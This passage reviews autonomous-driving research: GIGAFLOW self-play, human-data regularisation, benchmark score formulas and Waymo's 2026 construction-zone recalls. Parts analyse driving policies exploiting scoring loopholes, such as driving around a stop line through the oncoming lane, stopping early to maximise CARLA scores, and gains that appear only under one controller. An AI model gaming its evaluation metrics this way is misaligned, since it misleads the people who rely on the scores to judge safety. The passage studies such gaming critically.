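In a separate test, the policy drove an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before an incident. Any collision or road departure, however slight, counted as an incident. For comparison, the study cites an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for US drivers.

The two figures have little in common. GIGAFLOW's figure comes from its own simulator, where 50 copies of the policy drove together, all set to be cautious. The researchers turned off the random errors in vehicle movement and replaced the random traffic lights with CARLA's standard ones. They let the policy decide 15 times a second instead of about three, and made each vehicle appear 10 cm larger on every side. All the vehicles were 2 to 5.5 m long and at least 1.5 m wide, so there were no pedestrians, bicycles or large trucks. Distance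 divided by time gives an average speed of about 20 km/h.

This is a remarkable result for a traffic simulator, because 50 independent drivers almost never interfere with each other. It provides very little evidence about performance among unseen drivers, because the test included none.

### Randomisation or scale

GIGAFLOW uses far more variety and far more practice than earlier self-play, so its benchmark results alone can't show which matters. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tried to separate the two with shorter training runs, each using about 30% of the full computing budget. In separate runs, they removed the random errors in movement, the variation in vehicle dynamics, both of these, the reward weights as an input, and the random rewards altogether. This is the right design because the runs differ in variety but not in scale. However, the paper shows the results only in a bar chart,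 without stating or discussing the values. The shorter runs also can't show whether variety would matter as much after the full trillion steps.

Sisask and colleagues provide a rougher comparison, with randomised rewards but much less practice. They trained two kinds of network:

| | GIGAFLOW | Tartu, Deep Sets network | Tartu, Transformer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 9,500 years | 630 years | 57 years |
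| Parameters | 6 million | 0.6 million | 0.6 million |
| Driving score, Leaderboard 1.0 routes | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| Route completed | 97% | 56% | 84% |
| Waymax score | 99.2 | 93.6 | 96.4 |

Randomised rewards were not enough, but the amount of practice can't be the whole explanation either, since the Transformer completed more of its routes with a tenth of the experience. Its collision record in CARLA was broadly similar to GIGAFLOW's. It lost many of its points at red lights and stop signs, and most of the red-light violations the researchers reviewed came from a difference between CARLA's definition and theirs.

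In the remaining 16%, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane. The simulator penalised only crossing the line, so this manoeuvre carried no red-light penalty, a loophole that varying the weights can't close.

Sisask and colleagues found that their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until training included random, hidden differences of up to 10% in how each car responded to steering and acceleration. Without these differences, the policies steered too much or too little. This is good evidence that variety can matter separately from scale, although the variety here was in the vehicles rather than the drivers.

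### Self-play without random rewards

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler method in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, which came out in the same month as GIGAFLOW's first version. They gave every car the same reward: +1 for reaching its goal and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Copies of one policy, a network of about 50,000 parameters, drove all the cars. They trained it for a day on one graphics processor, using recorded Waymo scenes for the roads, starting positions and goals.

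On 10,000 held-out scenes, 99.8% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. The rates in the training scenes were almost identical. With 10,000 or more training scenes, the researchers found no significant difference between performance on training and held-out scenes.

These averages include many cars that start next to their goals and only have to stay put. Of the remaining cars, 99.4% reached their goals, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road, which raises the combined failure rate from below 0.8% to above 1%. Because each scene contains many cars, about 9% of scenes had at least one failure. The researchers estimate one crash per 30 minutes of driving. The scenes had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

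The held-out scenes come from the same dataset as the training scenes, and copies of the policy drive in both, so they are unseen only in the weaker sense. For a harder test, the researchers took 13 scenes that the policy had solved perfectly and moved the goals behind the cars, so that the cars had to reverse or make a U-turn. Fewer than 2% of cars in the training data had to do this, and most of those were pulling out of a parking space. The share of cars that reached their goals fell from 100% to 53.5%, and 10% collided.

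Fifteen minutes of further training brought it back to 100%. But that training used the same 13 scenes and 27 cars as the test, so the policy may have learned these particular turns rather than how to turn around in general. Testing it on a few more altered scenes, kept out of the training, would have shown which.

GIGAFLOW's cars get random destinations, many of them behind the car, and a random penalty for reversing. Some learn to make three-point turns and others drive around the block. Among other things, randomisation gives the cars practice in situations that would otherwise have been out of distribution, provided the designers think to vary the relevant conditions.

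### Conventions that people may not share

The way drivers settle who goes first is harder to vary. Suppose two cars approach a junction, one on the main road and one on a side road with a stop line:

| | Side-road car waits | Side-road car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Main-road car goes** | Both get through | Crash |
| **Main-road car waits** | Standstill | Both get through |

A reward for arriving safely doesn't favour either of the two good outcomes, in which the main road or the side road goes first. Copies of a policy can therefore settle on letting the side road go first, which would be dangerous among human drivers.

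Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters of this kind between copies of their policy. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome of only one encounter, so who went first seems to have depended on something else, perhaps the cars' positions and speeds. The reward did not cover giving way at stop lines, and there was nobody in the simulation to learn it from.

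The same policy stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, the policy usually passed behind them without stopping, but in 15% of tests it drove in front of them.

The GIGAFLOW approach addresses this objection by training a policy among drivers with many different rewards. The policy can't tell which driver has which reward, so it can't rely on any one of them to give way. The good results among CARLA's drivers and IDM support this to some extent.

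However, the Tartu policy also trained with varied rewards, and it still ignored stop lines. The weights change how heavily a driver is penalised for crashing or leaving the lane, but none of them represents a belief about who should go first. Since all the driving styles come from one network and practise together, they can share a convention even if they differ in everything else. A much larger training run might produce more cautious drivers, but there is no obvious reason it would teach them the human rule about who goes first.

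GIGAFLOW scored 0.62 for realism under Waymo's 2023 rules, compared with 0.72 for recorded driving and 0.66 for the best model in the comparison. Cars that never moved scored 0.50, and adding a little random noise to GIGAFLOW's positions raised its score by 0.02. We can therefore infer little from the score about who gives way at a junction.

### Tying self-play to human driving

The other answer is to bring back some human data. Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) argue that GIGAFLOW's reward, with its many individually tuned terms, takes too much work and is too brittle. They keep a simple reward and use a penalty to keep the policy close to an imitation network, as NOMAD does.

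The 30 minutes of recordings that lowered their collision rate in log replay are 0.04% of the Waymo training data. The imitation network trained on these recordings drove badly by itself, completing only 37% of replay scenarios. It seems to help by indicating which of the many workable ways to drive is the human one, while the driving skill comes from self-play.

With human data, the remaining collisions were also milder. The share with a change in speed above 15 mph, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23% to 2%. But the overall success rate rose only from 96.7% to 96.8%, partly because road departures rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The improvement is much smaller if a road departure counts as much as a collision.

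*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a large model of human driving instead of a small one. At every step, the self-play policy receives more reward for actions that are likely under that model and is penalised for diverging from it. This raised the realism score from 0.710 for plain self-play to 0.741. The best pure imitation model scored 0.766 but was about ten times slower to run.

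The two studies calculate the divergence in opposite directions, which affects what the penalty discourages. Suppose people push into a gap 1% of the time and a policy does so 50% of the time. In the direction that Chang and colleagues use, the divergence is:

0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.61

The penalty is only 0.64 in the direction that the 2026 study uses. If people push in half the time and the policy almost never does, the two values swap. The penalty in *SPACeR* is therefore larger when the policy has habits that people don't have, which is closer to the original objection, while the 2026 study's penalty is larger when the policy drops habits that people do have. Neither study tests how much the choice of direction matters.

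*TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation penalties tie a policy to the recorded driving and stop self-play from exploring beyond it. This could make the policy worse at handling emergencies, which recordings rarely contain. The paper also criticises GIGAFLOW for using synthetic maps and uniform vehicle dynamics. GIGAFLOW does use synthetic maps, but it varies how its vehicles accelerate and steer.

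All these results come from simulation. Cornelisse and colleagues describe replayed drivers and IDM as stand-ins for people and leave open how well the results carry over to the road. Replay is a particularly poor test of conventions because replayed drivers never react. SMART traffic in BehaviorBench is a better test because it learned from people and reacts. The plain self-play policy caused more collisions in that traffic than among copies of itself. A more direct test would repeat the 63 junction encounters with one of the two cars driven by a model fitted to recordings of how people give way, and then by a person in a driving simulator.

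## How benchmark scores weigh safety, progress and comfort

Most results in this field are reported as single scores, so how a formula penalizes a crash, a delay or a harsh stop affects which policies seem to cope with new conditions. For example, a policy that hits a pedestrian and then finishes its drive keeps half of its points in CARLA but none on nuPlan. GIGAFLOW's scores of 93 on CARLA's Leaderboard 1.0 routes and 93.8 on nuPlan are therefore not directly comparable.

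### nuPlan and NAVSIM

nuPlan multiplies a weighted average by four gates. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, set a drive's score to zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, leaves the drivable area, drives more than 6 m into oncoming traffic or makes almost no progress. Two smaller faults halve the score: a single collision with an object such as a traffic cone, and driving between 2 and 6 m into oncoming traffic.

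NAVSIM's PDM score (for Predictive Driver Model) works the same way with fewer parts. NAVSIM's second version replaced it with an extended PDM score:

| | nuPlan | PDM score | Extended PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | gate | gate | gate |
| Drivable area | gate | gate | gate |
| Driving direction | gate | no weight | gate |
| Minimal progress | gate | – | – |
| Traffic lights | – | – | gate |
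| Progress along the route | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Time to collision | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Speed limit | 4 | – | – |
| Lane keeping | – | – | 2 |
| Comfort | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2 |

Comfort has an eighth of the total weight in nuPlan (2 of 16), a sixth in the PDM score (2 of 12) and a quarter in its successor, the extended PDM score (4 of 16). The extended score has two stages. The planner makes one plan from the recorded situation, then plans again from about a dozen artificial starting points near where the first plan ended. The final score is the product of the two stage scores.

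Karnchanachari and colleagues call their scheme an initial proposal that is "hand-tuned for our dataset and simulation framework". They acknowledge that it rewards conservative driving, because a planner that avoids collisions and stays on the road may outscore one that tries to drive like a person. Their simplest baseline drives straight at constant speed and slows down only if it exceeds a maximum speed. It scored 0.37 out of 1 in reactive traffic and 0.73 in scenarios where the human driver was stationary in traffic.

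In the 2023 nuPlan competition, the winning team, CS Tu, scored 0.928 with replayed traffic, and the runner-up, AutoHorizon, scored 0.890. AutoHorizon did better on comfort (0.990 against 0.919). The published averages suggest that it would have won only if comfort had more than half of the weight, so small changes to the weights would not have reversed the order.

Of the next two teams, Pegasus had the higher total, even though AID did at least as well on all eight measures. Pegasus scored 0.817 to AID's 0.809 in replayed traffic and 0.851 to 0.838 in reactive traffic. The likely reason is that nuPlan applies the gates to each drive before it averages. Suppose one planner leaves the road and causes a collision in the same 8 of 100 drives, while another leaves the road in 6 drives and causes a collision in 6 different ones. The second planner is better on both measures, but it fails 12 drives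 instead of 8.

### CARLA and the advantage of stopping early

CARLA's driving score is route completion multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. The rules for Leaderboard 2.0 set these penalties at 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign.

Hitting one pedestrian on an otherwise perfect drive therefore gives a score of 50, the same as driving perfectly but stopping halfway. Running two red lights scores slightly lower, at 49.

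Because the factors multiply, a long route can make it worthwhile to give up. Suppose a policy has a 10 km route and runs one red light per kilometre:

| Distance driven | Route completed | Red lights run | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 10% | 1 | 7.0 |
| 2 km | 20% | 2 | 9.8 |
| 3 km | 30% | 3 | 10.3 |
| 5 km | 50% | 5 | 8.4 |
| 10 km | 100% | 10 | 2.8 |

The policy scores highest if it stops after 3 km. Each further kilometre multiplies the penalty by 0.7, so driving it raises the score only if the distance grows by a factor of more than 1/0.7, or 1.43. Going from 2 to 3 km multiplies the distance by 1.5, but going from 3 to 4 km multiplies it by only 1.33. Even with a further penalty of 0.7 for stopping, the score would be 7.2, more than twice the score for finishing.

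Bench2Drive keeps the multiplication but splits the test into 220 short routes. On a 200 m route, the same policy would run a red light about one time in five. It would average about 94 points if it always finished (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70) and about 49 if it stopped halfway, so stopping early no longer raises the score. Because the same driving scores 3 on a long route and 94 on short ones, results from long and short routes shouldn't be ranked together.

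Another solution is to calculate the score as the completed share divided by 1 + 0.4 × the number of infractions. The policy then gets 13.6 points for stopping at 3 km and 20 for finishing. With a constant rate of infractions, this score always rises with distance, so stopping never helps. However, after many infractions, another one barely lowers the score.

### How much a gate weighs

Within a single drive, a safety gate prevents a comfortable ride from making up for a safety failure. But a benchmark averages scores over many drives, so greater comfort in some drives can offset safety failures in others.

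In a set of 100 otherwise perfect nuPlan drives, one at-fault crash with another vehicle lowers the average score by one point. Covering 3.2% less distance in every drive has the same effect, because progress has 5/16 of the weight. For the PDM score, the equivalent is 2.4%. These figures are surprisingly close to the two percentage points in Valiente and colleagues' weighted sum, even though that sum looks much more lenient than a gate.

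The weight of a gate also depends on how good the rest of the driving is. A crash takes 100 points from an otherwise perfect drive, but only 60 from one that would have scored 60 because it was slow and uncomfortable.

Whether a benchmark treats something as a gate, a term in the average or neither can matter more than any choice of weights. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, showed this with driving direction, which has no weight in the PDM score. They took paths that followed the route and shifted them sideways by up to 3.5 m without changing the speed. They selected 42 pairs of original and shifted paths in which both passed the gates, had identical marks for time to collision and comfort, and made nearly the same progress. The shifted paths travelled an average of 8.8 m against the traffic direction, but the mean difference in PDM score was 0.000019.

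The researchers then scored the same paths with direction included:

| Treatment of driving direction | Average change in score for going the wrong way |
|---|---|
| No weight (the PDM score) | about 0 |
| Weight of 2 in the average | −0.157 |
| Weight of 5 in the average | −0.278 |
| Gate | −0.797 |

If the other weights stay at 5, 5 and 2, a weight of 2 can lower the score by at most 2/14 (0.143), so the recalculation must have differed in some detail. The paths and measurements are the same in every row, and only the role of direction in the formula changes.

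A gate can also decide whether a planner seems to have improved. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, present CLAP-AD, a planning module that predicts a path and then rates several possible speeds along it for safety. When they put it into an existing planner, LTFv6, the extended PDM score rose from 31.9 to 38.0. These are some of the components:

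| | Stage 1, before | Stage 1, after | Stage 2, before | Stage 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (gate) | 96.6 | 98.8 | 79.9 | 90.3 |
| Drivable area (gate) | 86.7 | 87.6 | 75.6 | 79.1 |
| Time to collision | 95.1 | 98.0 | 76.1 | 87.7 |
| Progress | 84.5 | 78.2 | 89.6 | 78.8 |
| Extended comfort | 76.4 | 37.8 | 66.7 | 51.6 |

Extended comfort measures whether consecutive plans have similar motion. With the published weights and excluding lane keeping, changes in the metrics outside the gates lower the weighted average by about 6 points in stage 1 and 1.4 in stage 2, so the improvement comes mostly from the gates. The 6.1-point increase doesn't show that driving became slower and less steady while collisions in stage 2 fell by half, a trade many people would accept.

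### When planners train on the score

Many developers now use a benchmark's score, or something close to it, as the reward in reinforcement learning. Training then pushes the planner toward whatever the formula counts, and nothing stops the parts it leaves out from getting worse. Zhu and colleagues compared several planners before and after this kind of training, and scored the same plans with both versions of the PDM score:

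| Planner | Change in PDM score | Change in extended score | Change in direction measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, version 1 to 2 | +0.029 | +0.003* | −0.013 |
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.042 | +0.019 | −0.013 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.026 | +0.019 | −0.001* |
| NoRD | +0.108 | +0.097 | +0.017 |

\* The study's statistical checks do not support a change.

Nearly all of DiffusionDrive's improvement disappears under the extended score. Its direction measure fell, and its comfort measure, which covers the planned motion together with the motion just before it, fell by 0.093. NoRD improved on both scores and on direction, so training on an incomplete score doesn't necessarily worsen the aspects of driving it leaves out. But NoRD started from 0.738, well below the others, so it had more room to improve on everything.

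A planner called TOAD searches for a high-scoring plan while it drives, without changing its network. On difficult scenes, one round of search raised the top-rated candidate's PDM score by 0.008, while its direction measure fell from 0.94 to 0.91. In the version of TOAD built for the extended score, which includes direction, the measure rose slightly with search. The two versions differ in other ways too, but this is what one would expect if the direction measure fell in the first version because the PDM score leaves direction out.

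Component scores can also mislead. NAVSIM sets progress to zero whenever a plan fails a safety gate, so the progress score can rise because plans are safer rather than faster. NoRD's progress score rose by 0.091, although its plans became slightly slower and 0.66 m shorter on average. The increase came from more plans passing the gates (92%, up from 82%). Among the plans that passed, progress hardly changed (0.846 before, 0.847 after).

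#### Weights that have no effect

Comfort has a sixth of the weight in the PDM score, but plans failed the comfort test in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations (0.14%). Because every plan within the comfort limits gets full marks, the test does little to distinguish planners, whatever its weight. BehaviorBench scores comfort on a sliding scale, which is one reason the comfort weight could change the ranking there.

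Plans that drive very differently can still get the same score under this threshold. The second version of DiffusionDrive chooses among 800 candidate plans. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, candidates tied for the highest PDM score, 147 of them on average. The tied plans' peak sideways acceleration typically ranged from about 1 to more than 6 m/s².

nuPlan's comfort test has a similar blind spot. Zhu and colleagues examined Plan-R1, a planner whose reward gives progress a tenth of the weight instead of nuPlan's five sixteenths. Training still raised its progress and its overall nuPlan score, from 0.855 to 0.889 in replayed traffic. The largest change in forward acceleration became sharper by 0.14 m/s³ on average, but the share of drives that passed the comfort test did not clearly change.

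The researchers replaced the pass mark for comfort with three sliding scales to see whether a finer measure would change the ranking. DiffusionDrive's second version stayed ahead of its first on all three, although the strictest scale reduced its lead by a quarter to a third. This ranking is therefore fairly robust to how comfort is defined, as long as comfort keeps its small weight.

#### Gains that depend on the controller

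NAVSIM scores the motion of a simulated car as a controller steers it along the plan, not the plan itself. The controller makes this motion much smoother than the plan. After training, ReCogDrive-2B's average peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² in its plans, but only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s² in the scored motion.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the gains survive without this smoothing. They ran planners in a closed-loop simulator for four seconds, with a new plan every half second. In one condition the usual controller followed the plan, and in the other the simulator moved the car exactly as planned, which they call playback. The 288 scenes, the scoring and the replayed traffic were the same in both. These are the changes in PDM score after optimization:

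| Planner | With the controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

For three of the five planners, the gain turned into a loss. Qwen-Drive's trained version left the road in 27 scenes with the controller and in 111 with playback. Most of its individual plans included slowing down, but each new plan tended to start at a higher speed than the previous one had specified. The average increase at each update was 2.2 m/s with playback and 0.6 m/s with the controller. When the trained version followed its first plan without replanning, switching to playback hardly affected its score, so the problem seems to build up over repeated plans.

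Changing the weights of the score's five components is unlikely to fix this reversal, because Qwen-Drive's average on every component fell with playback and none fell with the controller. The reversal is closer to the generalisation problems in the rest of this field. ReCogDrive's reward came from a score that includes the controller, so playback was a new condition for it, as a new driver style or city would be.

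A real car also has a controller, and Zhu and colleagues accept that a planner and controller can legitimately work well together. The reversals show that an improvement measured with one controller applies only to that pairing, so a developer who installs the planner in another vehicle would have to test it again. They don't show that the trained planners are worse on the road. The size of the losses may also not be typical, because the scenes are short and come from a set chosen because another planner had failed in them.

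### Direct tests of the weights

Few benchmark papers report what happens to their rankings under other weights. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, are an exception. Their dataset contains 20,000 clips of unusual driving situations, and their score for a five-second plan is:

S = (no at-fault collision) × (drivable area) × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × human-likeness)

Human-likeness measures how closely the plan follows what the recorded driver did. It gets half the weight because Huang and colleagues consider the recorded driver the best available guide in unusual situations. Someone who thinks there are several good ways to pass a work zone might reasonably give it much less weight.

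They trained six versions of one planner, nuVLA. One learned only from recorded driving. The others also learned to answer questions about distances and positions (spatial), about the right decision, or about what would happen after a different decision (counterfactual), in various combinations:

| Extra training | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | Comfort | Human-likeness | Score |
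|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.87 | 92.10 | 87.38 | 99.70 | 55.22 | 64.98 |
| Spatial | 95.36 | 92.99 | 91.52 | 99.61 | 61.65 | 70.64 |
| Decision | 96.25 | 94.08 | 90.30 | 99.90 | 61.01 | 70.91 |
| Spatial, decision | 96.84 | 94.96 | 90.55 | 99.70 | 60.34 | 71.63 |
| Decision, counterfactual | 96.24 | 95.36 | 90.35 | 99.80 | 61.26 | 72.04 |
| All three | 96.25 | 96.25 | 90.73 | 99.70 | 62.18 | 73.09 |

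Huang and colleagues report that the version with all three kinds of training came first under all five sets of weights they tried, and that every version with extra training beat the one without. Their main conclusions therefore don't depend on giving human-likeness half the weight.

The order of the versions in between is less certain. The version with decision and counterfactual training scores 0.41 points higher overall than the one with spatial and decision training, with 0.92 points more on human-likeness and 0.20 fewer on progress. The averages suggest that the two would be nearly level if progress had 60–80% of the weight, and would probably swap places if it had more. Comfort hardly affects the order, because all six versions score above 99 on it.

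Correlations between measures also provide evidence about weights. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues compared Bench2Drive's comfort measure with the driving score for a range of methods on the 220 routes, and found that comfort falls as the driving score rises. If that reflected a real conflict, the weight given to comfort would strongly affect benchmark results, and the methods that drive best in CARLA would give the least comfortable rides.

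The researchers warn against this reading. They leave comfort out of their main comparison because of measurement problems that they analysed in another paper, *Comfortably Stuck*. A car that gets stuck early can look comfortable because it is not moving, while a car that completes its route has to brake for pedestrians and swerve around obstacles. To test for a real conflict, researchers would have to compare comfort over the same stretch of road, using only drives that completed it.

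### Alternatives to one fixed weighting

The simplest remedy is to publish the component scores, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. They also advise adding continuous measurements wherever the score uses a threshold. Readers can then see that CLAP-AD's gain in safety came with losses in progress and comfort. But a gated score can't be recalculated from averages, as the results for AID and Pegasus show, because averages don't reveal which failures happened in the same drive. Recalculating it requires the component scores for every drive, which would take up little space compared with the recordings they come from.

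With those data, anyone could also report rankings over a range of weights, or the break-even weight for each pair of policies. This would show which conclusions almost everybody should accept and which depend on taste. Somebody would still have to choose the range, and varying only the weights in the average would not test the effect of the gates. A more demanding test would also turn each gate into a weighted term and some of the weighted terms into gates, as Zhu and colleagues did with driving direction.

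A Pareto frontier, like the one for NOMAD's checkpoints, avoids weights altogether. It works well with two measures. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran one trained network with three settings for choosing among the speeds that it rated as safe:

| Speeds that count as safe | Choice among them | Efficiency | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated above 0.5 | Middle speed | 173.6 | 73.6 |
| Rated above 0.3 | Middle speed | 176.0 | 74.3 |
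| Rated above 0.3 | Highest speed | 252.8 | 69.5 |

Efficiency is higher for faster driving. The first setting is worse than the second on both measures, which rules it out. Neither of the other two beats the other on both measures, so the choice between them depends on whether 77 points of efficiency are worth 4.8 points of driving score. All three rows use the same network, so some of the apparent difference between policies on a leaderboard may come only from their settings.

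The frontier excludes fewer policies as more measures are added. For the five components in the table, all six versions of nuVLA are on the frontier except the one without extra training. The version trained on decisions and counterfactuals stays on it partly because it scores 0.1 points higher in comfort than the version with all three kinds of training. On a frontier, this difference counts the same as a large difference in collisions.

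A strict priority order, at the opposite extreme, ranks policies by at-fault collisions first, uses progress only to break ties, and uses comfort only to break any ties that remain. Many people talk about safety this way. But two policies rarely have exactly the same collision rate, so progress would almost never count. A policy with 12 collisions in 1,000 drives would also rank above one with 13, even though the difference is probably chance.

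Treating small differences as ties creates another problem. Here are three invented policies:

| | Collisions per 1,000 drives | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 70% |
| Policy B | 12 | 80% |
| Policy C | 14 | 90% |

Suppose a benchmark compares driving policies on collisions first, treats a difference of up to three collisions as a tie, and breaks ties by how far each policy gets. Policy B beats policy A because they tie on collisions and B gets further. Policy C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because it has four fewer collisions, so no policy ranks first.

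A fixed safety limit avoids this circularity. The benchmark could accept every policy with at most 15 collisions per 1,000 drives and rank those by progress. CLAP-AD chooses its speed in a similar way, discarding speeds rated unsafe and then picking from the rest by preference. But setting the limit still requires judging how much safety is enough, and lowering CLAP-AD's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 changed how it drove. Policies also get no credit for being much safer than the limit requires.

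There are also good reasons to keep a single score. Reinforcement learning needs one number as a reward, and a team choosing among hundreds of saved versions of a policy needs a rule for picking one. A formula that the organisers fix before the test also prevents each team from claiming victory on whichever measure suits it. Without a total score, most entrants in the nuPlan competition could probably have found one of the eight components to lead on. Readers can also compare results from different years, as long as the formula stays the same.

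Some conclusions in this section would hold under most reasonable weights, including CS Tu's win and the fully trained nuVLA's first place. For these results, a long table of component scores adds little to the total. But the total alone can't show which results depend on the choice of weights. DiffusionDrive's gain of 0.029 looked as solid as any other until somebody scored the same plans with a different formula.

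If a benchmark kept its official score and also released the results for every drive, teams would still have a fixed target, and readers could check whether a lead depends on the weights, a gate or a few unusual drives. These results would not have revealed the reversals under playback, because finding those required new simulations.

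## Waymo's robotaxis and closed freeway lanes

Outsiders have to judge Waymo's robotaxis from recall filings, regulators' statements and the crash figures the company publishes. They cannot rescore the cars' drives with a different formula.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began offering freeway rides in November 2025. During 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction, even after a software update meant to prevent this. That November, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways.

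### Two rounds of incidents

A US vehicle recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, with a plan to fix it. Waymo owns all of its robotaxis, so its recalls consist of software updates and limits on where the cars may drive. The company described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

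In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall all 3,871 cars capable of driving on freeways without a human driver.

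In the first version of the report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised better software but gave no date. According to the amended version of 2 July, Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, started to return to freeways on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, did not report the return until 29 July. Both dates could be right if the cars first drove without paying passengers, but the filing doesn't specify whether they did.

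The second round began on 1 October. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in a Vietnamese newspaper, both summarise the November filing and give the same counts:

| Dates in 2026 | Cars | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs |
| 19 April | 5 | Drove past ramp closure signs |
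| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into a work area |
| 1 October – 6 November | 8 | Entered lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered a coned-off work area |

That makes 13 entries before the first recall and 11 after it. The spring total may be incomplete, because Waymo mentions "these and other events" in the June filing.

*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited two of the autumn incidents as reasons for the ban. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day one car tried to pass a police traffic break. The three cars are probably among the eight in the table, since the filing's other three entries came four days later.

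### The ban and the second recall

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the DMV's power to impose such a targeted restriction comes from rules it adopted only in April.

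The DMV also pointed out that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective measures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. To return to freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the order did not require. It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

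On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where officers direct traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of cars at 4,488. This is more than in the June recall, partly because it includes cars with Waymo's sixth-generation driving system as well as the fifth.

The freeway suspension seems to have lasted into December. Early that month, FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* still mentioned the suspension and did not report that freeway service had resumed.

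### Rolling road blocks and hand signals

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains the traffic break, also called a rolling road block. One or more Highway Patrol cars join the freeway, turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes. Drivers are supposed to stay behind them. This opens a stretch of empty road ahead, where officers can remove debris or clear a crash.

On 6 November, officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris. A Waymo car tried to get around them, and several officers used their vehicles to block it. The car eventually stayed back with the other traffic, according to the Highway Patrol's account in Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

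Hogan didn't know about traffic breaks when he moved to California. His first one confused him, but he slowed down because he recognised that a police officer swerving in front of him with lights on did not want him to pass. A policy that misses this would treat the patrol car as a slow vehicle that keeps leaving a lane free. A simulated driver using IDM and MOBIL would overtake it as soon as the next lane was clear, because neither formula includes police instructions. Passing is dangerous even if the car doesn't hit a patrol car, since people on the road ahead may believe that no traffic is coming.

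Officers who direct traffic by hand also override the normal rules, so a driver may have to stop at a green light or go through a red one. On 8 May, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at an intersection, and it did. Cross traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

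The car recognised the officer's signal but did not keep obeying it. A policy has to remember the instruction and wait until the officer gives a new signal, even if the intersection is empty. A policy that chooses its action only from what is currently visible can't do this, however well it recognises hand signals.

Waymo described a similar failure in an earlier recall, in which its cars stopped for school buses but moved again while the buses still had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The two failures may not share a cause. For the hand signals, Tiền Phong reports that Waymo found its system did not retain the instruction well enough once the officer was out of sight.

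### Which part of the system failed

The June filing is much less specific. Waymo attributes the construction-zone entries to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". These are very different faults, because in the first the car recognizes the closure but enters it to avoid something it treats as worse. The "and/or" leaves unclear how many cars had each fault. The form's space for the cause is blank, and the only component listed is the whole driving system.

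Waymo's changes addressed both possibilities. It changed how the software recognises construction zones, how it ranks them against other hazards and how fast the car drives when it may be in one. It also changed its procedures for planned closures and let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered a zone. Even if the cars had stopped entering construction zones after that, it would have been hard to tell which change was responsible.

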